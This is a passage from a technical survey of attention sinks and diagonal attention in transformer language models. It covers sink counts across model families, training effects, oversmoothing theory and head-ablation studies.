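|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 77% | 70% | 62% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 75% | 0% |
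| Llama 2 7B | 92% | 90% | 0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 91% | 0% |

The results for random tokens show that most sinks don't depend on meaningful text. When the input is one token repeated, the sinks disappear in the three models that use RoPE. These models add no position vectors, so every copy of the token has the same vector in every layer and the first copy does not stand out. GPT-2 XL adds a learned position vector to each token, which distinguishes the first copy from the others.

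The kind of text made little difference across 17 sources, including web pages, court opinions and program code. Training a model to follow instructions usually made little difference either, although the share of sink heads in Mistral-7B fell from 97% to 88%.

#### Larger models

Evidence is mixed on whether larger models have more sinks. Gu and colleagues report a clear increase with size only in the Pythia family, but their appendix describes an increase within families in general. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) measures how active a head is by subtracting its sink weight from one. By this measure, larger models in the Llama, GPT-OSS, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 families have more of their heads dormant.

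BLOOM, a family of multilingual models, shows a slight trend in the other direction. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) classifies heads by how much they attend to the first position and how evenly they spread their attention. By this test, 44% of heads in the smallest of four BLOOM models have collapsed onto the first position, compared with 31% in the largest.

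BLOOM's position encoding, ALiBi, strongly affects which heads can form a sink. It lowers each attention score by the distance between the two tokens times a slope that is fixed for each head. In the models with 16 heads per layer, the slope is about 0.71 for the first head and 0.004 for the last. If BOS is 100 tokens back, its score drops by 71 in the first head but only 0.4 in the last. The collapsed heads are all among the later heads, which have small slopes. A head with a steep slope can hardly attend to BOS in a long text, so it has to attend locally.

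A model does not need a particular position encoding to form sinks, however. Gu and colleagues trained small models with six position encoding setups, including one with no explicit encoding, and found sinks in 18% to 36% of heads. The figure was 21% with ALiBi and 18% with RoPE.

#### Texts without BOS

Many tokenizers put BOS before the text automatically, but some do not, and researchers can leave it out. Kiya and colleagues compared the two cases on 64-token passages from Wikipedia, using the threshold of 0.3:

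| Model | Sink heads with BOS | Sink heads without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93% | 93% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 99% | 92% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 98% | 3% |

In the Llama models, whatever token comes first becomes the sink, while in Mistral the sink depends almost entirely on BOS. When Kiya and colleagues swapped BOS with the token in position 16, 64% of Mistral's heads had a sink at BOS in its new position and only 17% had one at the first position. In Llama 2 7B, 76% of heads had a sink at BOS and 92% had one at the first position, so at least two thirds had sinks at both.

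Mistral's 3% covers only the first position, so its heads may still use a sink elsewhere when BOS is missing. In *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, Oskin (2026) found that in an early layer of Mistral-7B, the BOS vector was 614 times as long as the median token's, and the first newline's was 712 times as long. Such long vectors usually accompany sinks, so the first newline might become the sink when BOS is absent.

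### How much attention goes to sinks

A model can have sinks in nearly all its heads even if those heads are rarely idle. Oskin measured the attention of all 1,024 heads in Mistral-7B on 100 passages of 2,048 tokens from four novels. About 60% of it went to sinks, which he defined broadly to include BOS, the first 64 positions, every newline and any other token that receives more than 5% of the attention in a passage.

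Oskin also counted how often each head gave at least 90% of its attention to these tokens. The median head did so for only 3.8% of queries, and a quarter of the heads for more than 22.6%. In Gu and colleagues' shorter texts, 97% of Mistral's heads passed the threshold for a sink. The two results are compatible because a head can give the first token a third of its attention on average and still take information from other tokens for nearly every query. Oskin's longer passages also make it harder for a head to concentrate 90% of its attention on a few tokens.

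Of the attention that did not go to sinks, 7.2% went from tokens to themselves and 8.1% to the preceding token, each about 3% of all attention. Nearly a fifth of the non-sink attention went to content words at least 65 tokens back, and about 45% went to tokens 2 to 64 back or to sentence openings, numbers and similar tokens.

Oskin then assigned each head to the category that received the largest share of its non-sink attention. That category was the token itself in 69 heads (7%) and the preceding token in 214 (21%). This criterion is much weaker than the one used to count diagonal heads in GPT-2 medium and Gemma 7B, where a share of heads similar to the 7% qualified. In the median head, the leading category received 23% of the non-sink attention, so few of the 69 heads are likely to reach the 40% of all attention that Súkeník and colleagues require.

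### How sinks appear during training

To see when sinks form, Gu and colleagues trained Llama-style models with about 60 million parameters, excluding embeddings, on 5 billion tokens. Sinks appeared between steps 1,000 and 2,000 and kept increasing. By the end of training, at step 20,000, 18% of heads had one. A model with a billion parameters reached 45%. Both shares are far below those of the public Llama models, which are larger and trained for much longer.

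When Gu and colleagues kept the number of training steps the same but limited the data to 50 or 100 million tokens, fewer than 1% of heads formed a sink. These models also began to overfit between 1,000 and 2,000 steps, just when sinks appeared in the model with more data. The researchers attribute the lack of sinks to the amount of data, not to overfitting, but the timing makes the two hard to separate.

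A higher learning rate produced more sinks. After 20,000 steps, 32% of heads had a sink at a rate of 0.0008, compared with 3% at a rate of 0.0001. Training the lower-rate model for 80,000 steps raised its share only to 6%, but it then predicted text slightly better than the higher-rate model, with a validation loss of 3.67 against 3.70. So a model does not need many sinks to predict well, at least at this size, and the number of sinks partly reflects how the model was trained.

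Gu and colleagues also carried out half of the test that would show whether weight decay favors sinks over diagonal attention. They varied the decay and counted the sink heads:

| Weight decay | Sink heads | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15.2% | 3.72 |
| 0.1 | 18.2% | 3.73 |
| 0.5 | 41.1% | 3.80 |
| 1.0 | 37.7% | 3.90 |
| 2.0 | 6.1% | 4.23 |
| 5.0 | 0.0% | 5.24 |

Moderately strong weight decay more than doubled the number of sinks, which is consistent with the cost argument. Decay of 2.0 or more damaged the model so much that sinks largely disappeared. But sinks also formed without any decay, and the common setting of 0.1 added only three percentage points, so the penalty from explicit decay can't be the main reason that sinks exist in these models. It might still influence whether heads use a sink or diagonal attention, but Gu and colleagues did not count diagonal heads, so their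 results don't show which patterns the additional sinks replaced.

### Surveys of whole attention maps

Researchers who count with fixed thresholds find only the patterns they already have in mind. Some studies instead sort whole attention maps, grids with one row for each query and one column for each attended token. A sink appears as a vertical stripe and diagonal attention as a line along the main diagonal. Súkeník and colleagues cite one such survey, *Motifs in Attention Patterns of Large Language Models* by Ivanitskiy, Diniz Behn and Wu Fung (2025), for the observation that sinks appear in many heads of each layer.

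In *Automated Attention Pattern Discovery at Scale in Large Language Models*, Katzy, Popescu and colleagues (2026) applied image recognition to the attention maps of StarCoder2, a family of code models. They trained a vision model on 72 million maps from Java files, hiding half of each map for the model to reconstruct. They first put the attention weights on a logarithmic scale, because the few tokens that receive most of the attention would otherwise have dominated the training.

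They then used the vision model to summarize about 110,000 maps from each head and grouped similar ones. They found vertical stripes, diagonal lines and nested squares, the last of which they believe no one had described before. In the model with 3 billion parameters, most heads produced only a few groups of maps. Many heads in the 7-billion-parameter model produced a wide variety of maps, especially in later layers, while the 15-billion-parameter model had fewer such heads. Giving each head a single label can therefore leave out a lot of variation between inputs.

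When Katzy and colleagues gave the models random tokens, most of the recognizable structure disappeared, including the squares. The sinks that Gu and colleagues measured in other models mostly remained with random tokens. This fits the view that a head defaults to a sink when there is no relevant information to retrieve, whereas the more elaborate patterns depend on the text's content.

The study can't provide the missing counts of diagonal heads, because it grouped each head's maps separately and the groups have no common labels across heads. Most of the diagonal lines in its examples run beside the main diagonal, so those tokens attend to others a certain distance back rather than to themselves. Katzy and colleagues link vertical stripes to heads that attend to rare words or single letters, but a sink would also produce a vertical stripe.

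### Where in the network the patterns lie

Gu and colleagues found that sinks are less common in the earliest layers in all the model families they examined. *On the Existence and Behavior of Secondary Attention Sinks* (2025) reports that the main sink appears at layer 1 in Llama 3.1-8B, at layer 2 in the two smallest Qwen3 models, and at layer 6 in Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters.

Heads in the layers before that need another way to ignore irrelevant tokens. Some seem to use local attention, such as the heads Shi and colleagues found in the first layers of Qwen3-4B. Others may average over many tokens. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) shows a head in layer 2 of Gemma-3-4B that spreads its attention broadly, and reports that this pattern occurs mainly in the lower layers.

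Once sinks have formed, their share of attention does not rise steadily with depth. In Oskin's measurements of Mistral-7B, it was between 35% and 39% in layer 0, 84% in layer 2, and between 35% and 39% again in layer 13. Some models also form secondary sinks in later layers. These appear at layer 16 in Qwen3-8B and mostly between layers 7 and 9 in Qwen3-32B, which has about 400 of them for every main sink.

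Diagonal heads seem to occur mainly in early and late layers. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) finds them there in Gemma 7B, and Barbero and colleagues found examples in the same model's first and last layers. The diagonal head shown for Gemma-3-4B is in layer 33 of a 34-layer model. This may be because sinks are harder to form in these layers. In the inner layers, token vectors point away from BOS, which makes sinks easy to form, but Súkeník and colleagues did not find this alignment throughout the outer layers. No one seems to have tested whether its absence causes heads to use diagonal attention instead.

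Counting has to work differently in vision transformers, which process image patches instead of words. They usually have no causal mask, so every patch can attend to every other patch, not just to the first and other earlier ones. Gu and colleagues mention work by Darcet and others (2023), who found patches with unusually long vectors that show up as artifacts in attention maps. Their positions can vary between images, so a measure of attention to the first position would miss them. There seem to be no counts of diagonal heads in vision transformers comparable to those for language models.

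### Models released in 2025 and 2026

The available counts of diagonal heads come from older or very small models. The most recent of the larger models is Llama 3.1-8B, released in July 2024. No one appears to have published a count for an open-weight model released in 2025 or 2026. The head in Gemma-3-4B, a 2025 model, shows that diagonal attention still occurs, but one example isn't enough to tell how common it is.

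There is more evidence on sinks. *Full Attention Strikes Back* (2026) finds that only a small minority of heads in two Qwen3 models with 30 billion parameters are good at retrieving distant tokens, and nearly all of them are in the second half of the network. Most of the other heads rely mainly on nearby tokens or on sinks. The study does not separate heads that rely on nearby tokens from heads that rely on sinks, and diagonal attention would count as attention to nearby tokens.

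Newer architectures also make sinks harder to count. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS (2025), every head has a built-in sink that can absorb attention without adding anything to the head's output. Counting only attention to BOS would miss this, so *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* uses the weight on the built-in sink for these models. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* still finds ordinary sinks at BOS in GPT-OSS-20B, particularly in the middle layers, and their strength rises and falls from layer to layer.

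The likely cause is that GPT-OSS alternates between layers that can attend to the whole text and layers that can attend only to a window of recent tokens. *Before Attention Sinks Form* (2026) points out that a head in a window layer must give BOS a weight of zero once BOS has left the window, so the zero is not evidence of whether the head would otherwise use a sink. When Gu and colleagues trained small models with such windows, the oldest token in the window typically did not become a sink in place of BOS.

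A single count for a whole model can mislead because it hides how sinks vary between layers. *Before Attention Sinks Form* reports that Llama's sinks are at full strength from the first layer measured, while Gemma's form early and strengthen later. Qwen3.6, a model family from 2026, repeatedly gains and loses sinks from layer to layer.

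## How each pattern limits mixing between tokens

A head that averages over several tokens tends to make their vectors more alike, and attending to a sink or to the current token avoids this. Barbero and colleagues argue that language models learn sinks for this reason, because a deep model applies attention dozens of times and needs a way to slow the mixing. But diagonal attention would slow it too, so the argument does not explain why sinks are so much more common.

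### Oversmoothing and cosine similarity

In oversmoothing, token vectors grow more similar as attention averages them together. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) traces the term to a 2018 study of graph neural networks, which pass information between connected points of a graph. Researchers reported the same effect in transformers in 2021. Some researchers test whether the token vectors become identical, others whether the angles between them shrink to zero, and others whether the matrix of all token vectors approaches rank one.

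Súkeník and colleagues use the angles. Their measure is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of the $T$ tokens in a text:

$$\rho = \frac{2}{T(T-1)}\sum_{i<j}\frac{x_i^\top x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

It equals 1 if all the vectors point in the same direction.

Suppose two tokens after BOS have the vectors (2, 1) and (2, −1), which have a cosine similarity of 0.60. Suppose also that $W_{VO}$ returns its input unchanged and BOS contributes nothing. The first token can't attend to the second, so equal attention here means the first attends to itself and the second divides its attention equally between the two.

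| Pattern | First token after the layer | Second token after the layer | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention sink | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | 0.60 |
| Diagonal attention | (4, 2) | (4, −2) | 0.60 |
| Equal attention | (4, 2) | (4, −1) | 0.76 |

Repeating the same layer with equal attention raises the similarity to 0.86 after two layers, 0.93 after three and 0.999 after ten. With a sink or diagonal attention, the similarity stays at 0.60.

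Cosine similarity can also rise under either pattern, even though the tokens exchange no information. If BOS contributed (2, 0) to both, their vectors would become (4, 1) and (4, −1), with a similarity of 0.88. Diagonal attention would give the same result if $W_{VO}$ kept only the first number of each vector.

### The argument that sinks prevent over-mixing

Barbero and colleagues connect sinks to both oversmoothing and over-squashing, in which a model's output loses its sensitivity to particular input tokens. Their theorem limits how much a change in one token's initial vector can alter another token's final vector. Information can travel between two tokens along many paths, and at each layer it either moves to another token or stays where it is. The limit is calculated by multiplying the attention weights along each path and adding the products.

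Suppose a change has to pass from token A to token B in one layer and from B to token C in the next. If B puts 30% of its attention on A and C puts 30% on B, the product of the two weights is 0.09. If a sink takes most of the attention and leaves only 1% for each step, the product is 0.0001. The theorem treats the attention weights as fixed, although changing a token also changes its attention scores and therefore the weights.

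Barbero and colleagues tested this idea in Gemma 7B by changing a single token in a prompt and measuring how much the change spread to other tokens' vectors through the layers. It spread less when the prompt began with BOS than when it didn't.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because removing BOS may do more than remove the sink. In small models that the same researchers trained with BOS always in first place, removing it raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, leaving the models barely able to predict text. If Gemma depends on BOS in a similar way, the test compares a working model with a damaged one.

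The test also measures sensitivity, which is different from similarity. If each of 1,000 tokens attends evenly to all 1,000, changing one token shifts every average by only a thousandth of the change. The head is hardly sensitive to any single token, but it outputs the same vector at every position, which is the worst case for oversmoothing.

### Context length and model size

If sinks control mixing, models should need more of them for longer texts. Barbero and colleagues trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the context length and keeping the number of tokens per training step the same. Models trained on contexts of 128 tokens formed almost no sinks, and those trained on longer contexts formed many more. All the models reached similar validation losses.

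The result fits both the over-mixing argument and the cost argument, in which longer texts raise the cost of diagonal attention but hardly change the cost of a sink. Counting diagonal heads in the short-context models would help separate the two explanations, but Barbero and colleagues counted only sinks.

They also compared the three sizes of Llama 3.1 on 170 prompts, counting a head as a sink only if it gave BOS more than 80% of its attention on average. The last column follows from their figures.

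| Model | Layers | Heads | Sink heads | Remaining heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% | about 550 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% | about 1,360 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% | about 3,500 |

The smallest model has far fewer sink heads here than in the count by Súkeník and colleagues because the threshold is different. In their count, more than 94% of its heads passed a cut-off of 40%.

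Barbero and colleagues attribute the increase to the greater risk of over-mixing in larger models. But the models differ in width and number of heads as well as in depth. The largest has almost 16 times as many heads as the smallest, and over six times as many heads that are not sinks. Perhaps the heads in larger models are more specialized, so each is useful on fewer tokens. That would raise the share of sinks even if mixing were harmless.

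### Where BOS stands during training

In a third experiment, Barbero and colleagues varied how they used the BOS token while training 120-million-parameter models on 30 billion tokens. Training normally joins many documents and cuts the result into fixed-length chunks, here of 2,048 tokens. A token can then attend to an unrelated document earlier in its chunk, unless the attention mask restricts it to its own document.

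| Attention allowed within | BOS in training | Sink heads with BOS at test | Sink heads without BOS | Loss with BOS | Loss without BOS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole chunk | None | 65% | 65% | 2.69 | 2.70 |
| Whole chunk | First in every chunk | 91% | 0.05% | 2.69 | 7.56 |
| Same document | None | not reported | 28% | not reported | 2.67 |
| Same document | Before every document | 83% | 50% | 2.67 | 2.68 |
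| Same document, plus the first BOS | First in every chunk | 91% | 0% | 2.67 | 7.78 |

(In the first row, the marker that ends each document in training served as BOS in the test.)

Models trained with BOS always in first place came to depend on it, while in the others the sink was whichever token came first. Barbero and colleagues conclude that the position matters more than the token. This is to be expected if the sink's purpose is to prevent mixing, because the first token never carries information from later ones.

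They also suggest that sinks might be a necessary side effect of training capable models on long contexts, but their own loss measurements are evidence against this, at least for models this small. The share of heads with a sink at the first token ranges from 28% to 91%, while the loss stays between 2.67 and 2.70 when the models are tested the way they were trained, though the model with 28% may use sinks at other positions, diagonal attention or neither.

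### Diagonal attention prevents mixing too

A head can avoid mixing tokens without writing zero, as long as it leaves other tokens out of what it writes (the soft switch). Súkeník and colleagues point out that if every token in a transformer attended only to itself, attention could not smooth anything. Preventing oversmoothing is therefore a reason for heads to use either a sink or diagonal attention, but not a reason to prefer the sink. The sink's advantage may be that it places less demand on the weights.

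Earlier work on networks without residual connections supports the point. He, Martens and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, looked for attention patterns that would keep token vectors distinct at the start of training. They considered a stack of attention layers with no MLPs, in which the value-output matrices together only rotate the vectors. If $\Sigma_0$ holds the dot products between all pairs of tokens at the start and $A_1, \dots, A_L$ are the attention matrices of the layers, the dot products at the end are

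$$\Sigma_L = (A_L\cdots A_1)\,\Sigma_0\,(A_L\cdots A_1)^\top$$

Under diagonal attention every $A_l$ is the identity matrix, so $\Sigma_L = \Sigma_0$ and the tokens remain exactly as similar as they were.

He and colleagues nevertheless rejected pure diagonal attention as a starting point for training. When a token gives itself almost all its attention, small changes in the scores barely affect the weights, so the query and key matrices would receive hardly any training signal and the heads would stay diagonal. This is a problem only at the start of training, and a head can still learn diagonal attention later. The problem also doesn't favor sinks over diagonal attention, because a head that gives BOS 99% of its attention is just as insensitive to small changes in the scores.

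Diagonal attention can't prevent every kind of collapse. Nait Saada, Naderi and Tanner (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, distinguish two kinds in networks with random weights. In the first, a single softmax layer makes the token vectors nearly identical when the text is long, because random attention is close to an even average. Diagonal attention avoids this. The second builds up over many layers and comes partly from repeated multiplication by random matrices, which also happens in networks without attention. The rotations in the setup of He and colleagues prevent this, because a rotation leaves the angles between vectors unchanged.

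### How the residual connection and W_VO can undo mixing

Dense attention can make tokens more similar, but it does not always do so. Dovonon and colleagues analyze a simplified transformer with a residual connection and the same attention weights and value-output matrix $W_{VO}$ in every layer. Averaging preserves what the tokens have in common and shrinks their differences. If it shrinks the differences to 10% of their size and $W_{VO}$ then multiplies everything by 0.5, each layer, including its residual connection, multiplies the common part by 1.5 and the differences by 1.05. After ten layers, the common part has grown about 58-fold and the differences only 1.6-fold, so the token vectors point in almost the same direction.

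If $W_{VO}$ multiplies by −0.5 instead, the head subtracts mostly what the tokens share. Each layer multiplies the common part by 0.5 and the differences by 0.95, so after ten layers 0.1% of the common part and 60% of the differences remain. This works only with a residual connection, because without one each layer would multiply the common part by −0.5 and the differences by −0.05, and the common part would dominate again.

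Dovonon and colleagues also measured how token similarity changes with depth in pretrained models. Tokens became more similar in four image models trained on the large ImageNet collection, but less similar in a small image model trained on a different collection. In a version of BERT, the similarity rose and fell from layer to layer.

Súkeník and colleagues show that for any text whose token vectors are linearly independent, there is a $W_{VO}$ that preserves the direction of every token in every layer, even when attention is uniform. For two tokens $z_1$ and $z_2$, this matrix sends $z_1$ to itself and $z_2$ to $z_2 - z_1$. Averaging the two results at the second position cancels $z_1$ and leaves half of $z_2$. But the matrix depends on the text, while a trained head uses the same $W_{VO}$ for every text. Súkeník and colleagues consider it unrealistic that training would find a solution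 in which attention only rescales each token.

### When denser attention makes tokens more similar

Theorem 5.1 of Súkeník and colleagues deals with a single $W_{VO}$ and a whole distribution of texts. They let a head's attention change gradually from diagonal to uniform, meaning that each token attends evenly to itself and everything before it. With $z_i$ for the normalized vector that the head reads, $\beta$ for the length of the residual stream relative to it, and $\lambda$ running from 0 (diagonal) to 1 (uniform), the token's vector after the head has acted is

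$$y_i(\lambda) = \beta z_i + W_{VO}\Big[(1-\lambda)\,z_i + \frac{\lambda}{i}\sum_{j\le i} z_j\Big]$$

They start from diagonal attention instead of a sink because a sink that contributes nothing would only scale the uniform average up or down.

The theorem assumes that each token consists of a shared average vector plus a random deviation, and that the deviations have the same statistics at every position and for every pair of positions. The expected dot product of any two updated tokens must also be positive. What matters then is how $W_{VO}$ treats the difference $\Delta z = z_i - z_j$ between two tokens:

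- **Condition (i):** if $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta z^\top W_{VO}\,\Delta z] > 0$, denser attention makes tokens more similar. The head writes differences that on average point the same way as those in the residual stream. Diagonal attention reinforces them, and averaging removes this reinforcement.
- **Condition (ii):** if $\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\Delta z^\top W_{VO}\,\Delta z] + \mathbb{E}\|W_{VO}\,\Delta z\|^2 < 0$, denser attention makes tokens less similar. The head writes differences that point the opposite way, so diagonal attention partly cancels those in the residual stream, and averaging weakens the cancellation.

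If $W_{VO}$ multiplies every vector by a number $w$, condition (i) holds when $w$ is positive and condition (ii) holds when $w$ is between $-\beta$ and 0. In the two-token example, where $\beta$ is 1, changing from diagonal to equal attention raises the similarity from 0.60 to 0.76 when $w = 1$ and lowers it from 0.60 to 0.32 when $w = -0.5$.

If $w$ is below $-\beta$, neither condition holds, and the head reverses the direction of the differences. As attention becomes denser, the dot products between token vectors keep rising, but the vectors' lengths first fall and then rise. The theorem therefore guarantees greater similarity only up to the point where the lengths are smallest. With $\beta = 1$ and $w = -2$, that point is halfway between diagonal and uniform attention.

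Condition (ii) can't hold without a residual connection, because $\beta$ is then 0 and a squared length is never negative. A stronger residual connection makes the condition easier to meet if the head writes reversed differences. The deleting heads that Elhage and colleagues describe might do this, since they write back the negative of part of what they read.

The theorem is about an approximation of the average cosine similarity, which divides the expected dot product by the expected lengths instead of averaging the ratio itself. This may be why Súkeník and colleagues have softened their claim. In their conference abstract, they claimed to give conditions under which dense attention "provably smooths more than sparse attention", but in the current version of the paper they write only that it "is expected to smooth more", which is the accurate wording.

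### Measurements in four models

Súkeník and colleagues tested the theorem on Llama 3 8B, Gemma 7B, Mistral-7B and GPT-2 XL, using web text, Wikipedia and code. In texts of 512 tokens, the theorem's approximation was never off by more than 0.1 for any head.

About half of the heads met condition (i) and few met condition (ii). The rest met neither, so the theorem makes no general prediction for them. Most heads that met a condition behaved as predicted, whether the researchers compared the learned attention with no mixing or with uniform attention. The researchers excluded sink heads from this test because a sink is far from any pattern between diagonal and uniform. This may have ruled out most heads in Llama 3 8B.

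Súkeník and colleagues also separated the effect of $W_{VO}$ from that of the attention pattern. When each token received only its own contribution, the average similarity between tokens fell, so $W_{VO}$ alone tends to make tokens more distinct. The learned attention pattern raised the similarity to slightly above its level before the head acted, and replacing that pattern with uniform attention raised it much further. The value-output matrices in these models therefore counteract some mixing, but not nearly enough to offset uniform attention.

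How much a head raised the similarity depended on how evenly it spread its attention. Súkeník and colleagues rate evenness from 0, when each token attends to only one token, to 1, when attention is uniform. Heads rated above about 0.6 raised the similarity noticeably more. In some models, the few most uniform heads had a smaller effect than those just below them, and a few heads raised the similarity less under uniform attention than with no mixing.

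GPT-2 XL was the main exception. Uniform attention raised its average similarity less, and more of its heads met condition (ii), though still a minority. On program code, many of its heads that met condition (i) mixed tokens less under uniform attention than under their learned pattern, contrary to the prediction. These heads already had ratings above 0.8, so the replacement only slightly changed how evenly they spread their attention. GPT-2 XL is also the only one of the four models whose normalization step changes the cosine similarity between tokens. Súkeník and colleagues leave the effect of normalization to future work.

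### From one head to a deep model

These measurements describe one head acting once. A single head adds little to the residual stream, so the researchers scaled its output up to the length of the whole layer's output. If the 32 heads in a layer produced unrelated vectors of equal length, each would need scaling by a factor of about 5.7. The results therefore show what would happen if the entire layer behaved like that head, whereas in the real layer one head can reverse what another has done.

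The enlargement also affects condition (ii), because it increases the squared term more than the other term. A head that multiplies differences by $-0.3\beta$ meets the condition, but a fivefold enlargement changes the factor to $-1.5\beta$, which does not. It is unclear from the paper whether its count of heads uses the enlarged outputs or the actual ones. If it uses the enlarged outputs, more heads may meet condition (ii) at their actual size than were counted. The enlargement does not affect condition (i).

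Súkeník and colleagues expect the effects to accumulate with depth if the same condition holds in successive layers and the model has no MLPs. Real models have an MLP after every attention step, which can pull similar vectors apart again. In all four models, the average cosine similarity stayed positive from the first layer to the last, but a positive average is far from collapse. Later layers can also amplify small differences, so high similarity does not by itself mean the model has lost the information that distinguishes its tokens.

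The test with uniform attention is also limited because it changes the attention pattern but keeps the weights that the model learned with its original pattern. A model trained with denser attention might learn value-output matrices that subtract more of what the tokens share. The measurements show that these four models rely on their learned attention patterns to limit mixing, but other models could limit it in other ways.

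## What happens when heads and sink tokens are altered

To test which heads and sinks matter, researchers remove a head's output, or change what a sink token contributes, and measure the effect on the model. An attention map can't show whether a head is idle, because it doesn't show whether the token that gets most of the attention contributes a short vector or a long one.

### A head that works on code

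Guo and colleagues found that head 25 of layer 16 in Llama 2-7B has an attention sink on Wikipedia text but attends to other tokens on code from GitHub. When they set the head's value vectors to zero, the model's predictions became much worse on code and hardly changed on Wikipedia, so in this case the attention map correctly showed where the head mattered.

Many other heads in the model also behave differently on different kinds of text. Guo and colleagues focused on this one because its condition is easy to describe, so this one example doesn't show how often a sink means that a head is idle.

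### Removing heads input by input

Sandoval-Segura, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying and Evaluating Inactive Heads in Pretrained LLMs*, tested this on a larger scale. They used 14 models from the Llama 3, OLMo-2 and Qwen2.5 families and compared several ways to recognize an idle head:

| Score | Head looks idle if the score is |
|---|---|
| Average attention to the first token | high |
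| Average entropy of the attention weights (how widely they spread) | low |
| Length of the first token's value vector | low |
| Average length of all value vectors | low |
| Length of the head's output at the last token | low |
| Average length of the head's output | low |

Each score also has a version divided by its average over the heads in the same layer, for 12 scores in total.

For each input, the researchers scored every head, set the outputs of those that looked idle to zero and recorded the model's answer, so the heads removed could differ from question to question. They varied the cut-offs to remove up to about 30% of heads, and removed heads at random for comparison. The main test was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, with five worked examples before each question. They repeated the experiment on PIQA, which tests physical common sense, and WinoGrande,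 which tests whether a model can tell what pronouns refer to.

The table shows the average share of heads they could remove while keeping accuracy within 1% of the original model:

| Benchmark | First-token attention | Best of the other 11 scores |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.6% | 12.2% |
| PIQA | 10.0% | 21.4% |
| WinoGrande | 6.9% | 14.5% |

On MMLU, first-token attention missed more than 7% of heads. The best measure was the average length of a head's output relative to its layer. It ranked first for 8 of the 14 models and in the top three for 13.

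The comparison somewhat favors the new scores, because the last column uses whichever of the 11 worked best for each model. But one of them, relative output length, does better than first-token attention on MMLU even when used for every model. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues don't list its result for five models, but if we count those as zero removable heads, its average is still 8.8%, nearly twice that of first-token attention.

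#### Sinks at other positions

Some of the missed heads may have had a sink other than the first token. Almost 60% of the gap comes from four versions of one model, OLMo-2 7B. OLMo-2 models often have a second sink later in the text, and in Qwen2.5-7B the sink tends to be the second token. The output score found heads with both kinds of sink, which a score based only on the first token can easily miss.

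Text length also affects the first-token score, and the MMLU prompts have around 3,000 tokens. Selecting 15% of the heads in the instruction-tuned OLMo-2 model required a cut-off of 7.7% of attention on MMLU but 26.5% on PIQA. The selected heads were mostly in later layers on MMLU, while many were in early layers on PIQA. When heads were selected by relative output length instead, the cut-off stayed between 43% and 48% of the layer's average on all three benchmarks, and the share of selected heads in each layer was stable.

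"Inactive" is a loose description under these cut-offs, because some of the selected heads write nearly half as much as an average head in their layer. Removing a head without losing accuracy shows that the model can answer those questions without it, not that the head wrote nothing.

The results for individual models are also erratic. Using first-token attention to select heads, Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove 31% of heads from the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1-8B on PIQA but only 1% on MMLU. For the base version, they could remove 0% on PIQA and 9% on MMLU.

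They also measured the length of each head's output before the final matrix that writes it to the residual stream, which could be a problem because this matrix can lengthen or shorten a vector. They repeated the test in three models, measuring the length after the matrix instead. The average share of removable heads on MMLU was 8.3%, compared with 8.6% when measured before it, so the choice made little difference overall.

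### Idle on a whole text or at single tokens

Súkeník and colleagues found that more than 94% of the heads in Llama 3.1-8B give BOS at least 40% of their attention, yet Sandoval-Segura and colleagues could remove only 17% of this model's heads on MMLU. The two studies used different texts and measured different things. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues removed a head's output at every token of an input, so they could not remove a head that is idle at most tokens but essential at a few.

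Such a head could still look idle on average. If it writes vectors of length 8 at 30 of 3,000 tokens and nothing elsewhere, its average output length is only 0.08. Gemma's apostrophe head might look like this in a text with few apostrophes, but removing it would still harm the predictions that depend on it.

Guo and colleagues define dormancy for a head at a particular token, but their test of the code head also covers whole texts. A small average change on Wikipedia could hide a few tokens where the head matters. The 12% average on MMLU therefore doesn't measure how often heads are idle at individual tokens, and they could be idle much more often. It also applies only to multiple-choice questions that the model answers in one step. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues left longer generated answers to future work because wrongly removing one head could spoil the rest of the answer.

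### Sinks that add a shared vector

Changing a sink's value vector is a more selective test than removing a head because it mainly affects the tokens that attend to the sink. Fesser and colleagues used this test to distinguish two kinds of sink in pretrained vision transformers. A suppressing sink has a value vector close to zero, as in their damping task, so a head can attend to it and add almost nothing to a token. A broadcasting sink has a value vector of normal length and adds nearly the same vector to every token that attends to it.

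Both kinds occur in DINOv2-G, a large image model. In one group of heads, mostly in early and middle layers, the sink's value vector is less than 20% of the usual length. The other group is mostly in deeper layers, and its sinks have value vectors of the usual length.

Fesser and colleagues then changed the sinks and measured how far the vectors of the image patches moved in the final layer:

| Change | Suppressing sink | Broadcasting sink |
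|---|---|---|
| Set the sink's value vector to zero | Little effect | Large effect |
| Use the head's average sink value | Little effect | Small effect |
| Use the sink value from another image | Little effect | Small effect |
| Use an ordinary token's value | Large effect | Large effect |
| Remove attention to the sink | Large effect | Large effect |

The suppressing sinks behave as the idle-head account predicts, and respond to these changes much as the trained sink in the damping task did.

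The broadcasting sinks matter to the model, but a sink value from a different image works almost as well as the original. In the heads tested, the shared vector therefore seems to carry little information about the image and to act mostly as a constant offset, like the one BOS adds in a language model.

This also affects the counts of inactive heads. If a head always adds the same vector, later layers can come to depend on it, so removing that vector may damage the model even though the head carries no information about the input. Sandoval-Segura and colleagues always replaced head outputs with zero. Replacing them with each head's average output might have shown that more heads were dispensable.

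#### Necessary sinks without the message

Fesser and colleagues showed another limit of zeroing, using a small model they trained to add a transformed copy of one selected token to every position. Both of the model's layers use that token as a sink, and zeroing the token's value in either layer greatly increased the error.

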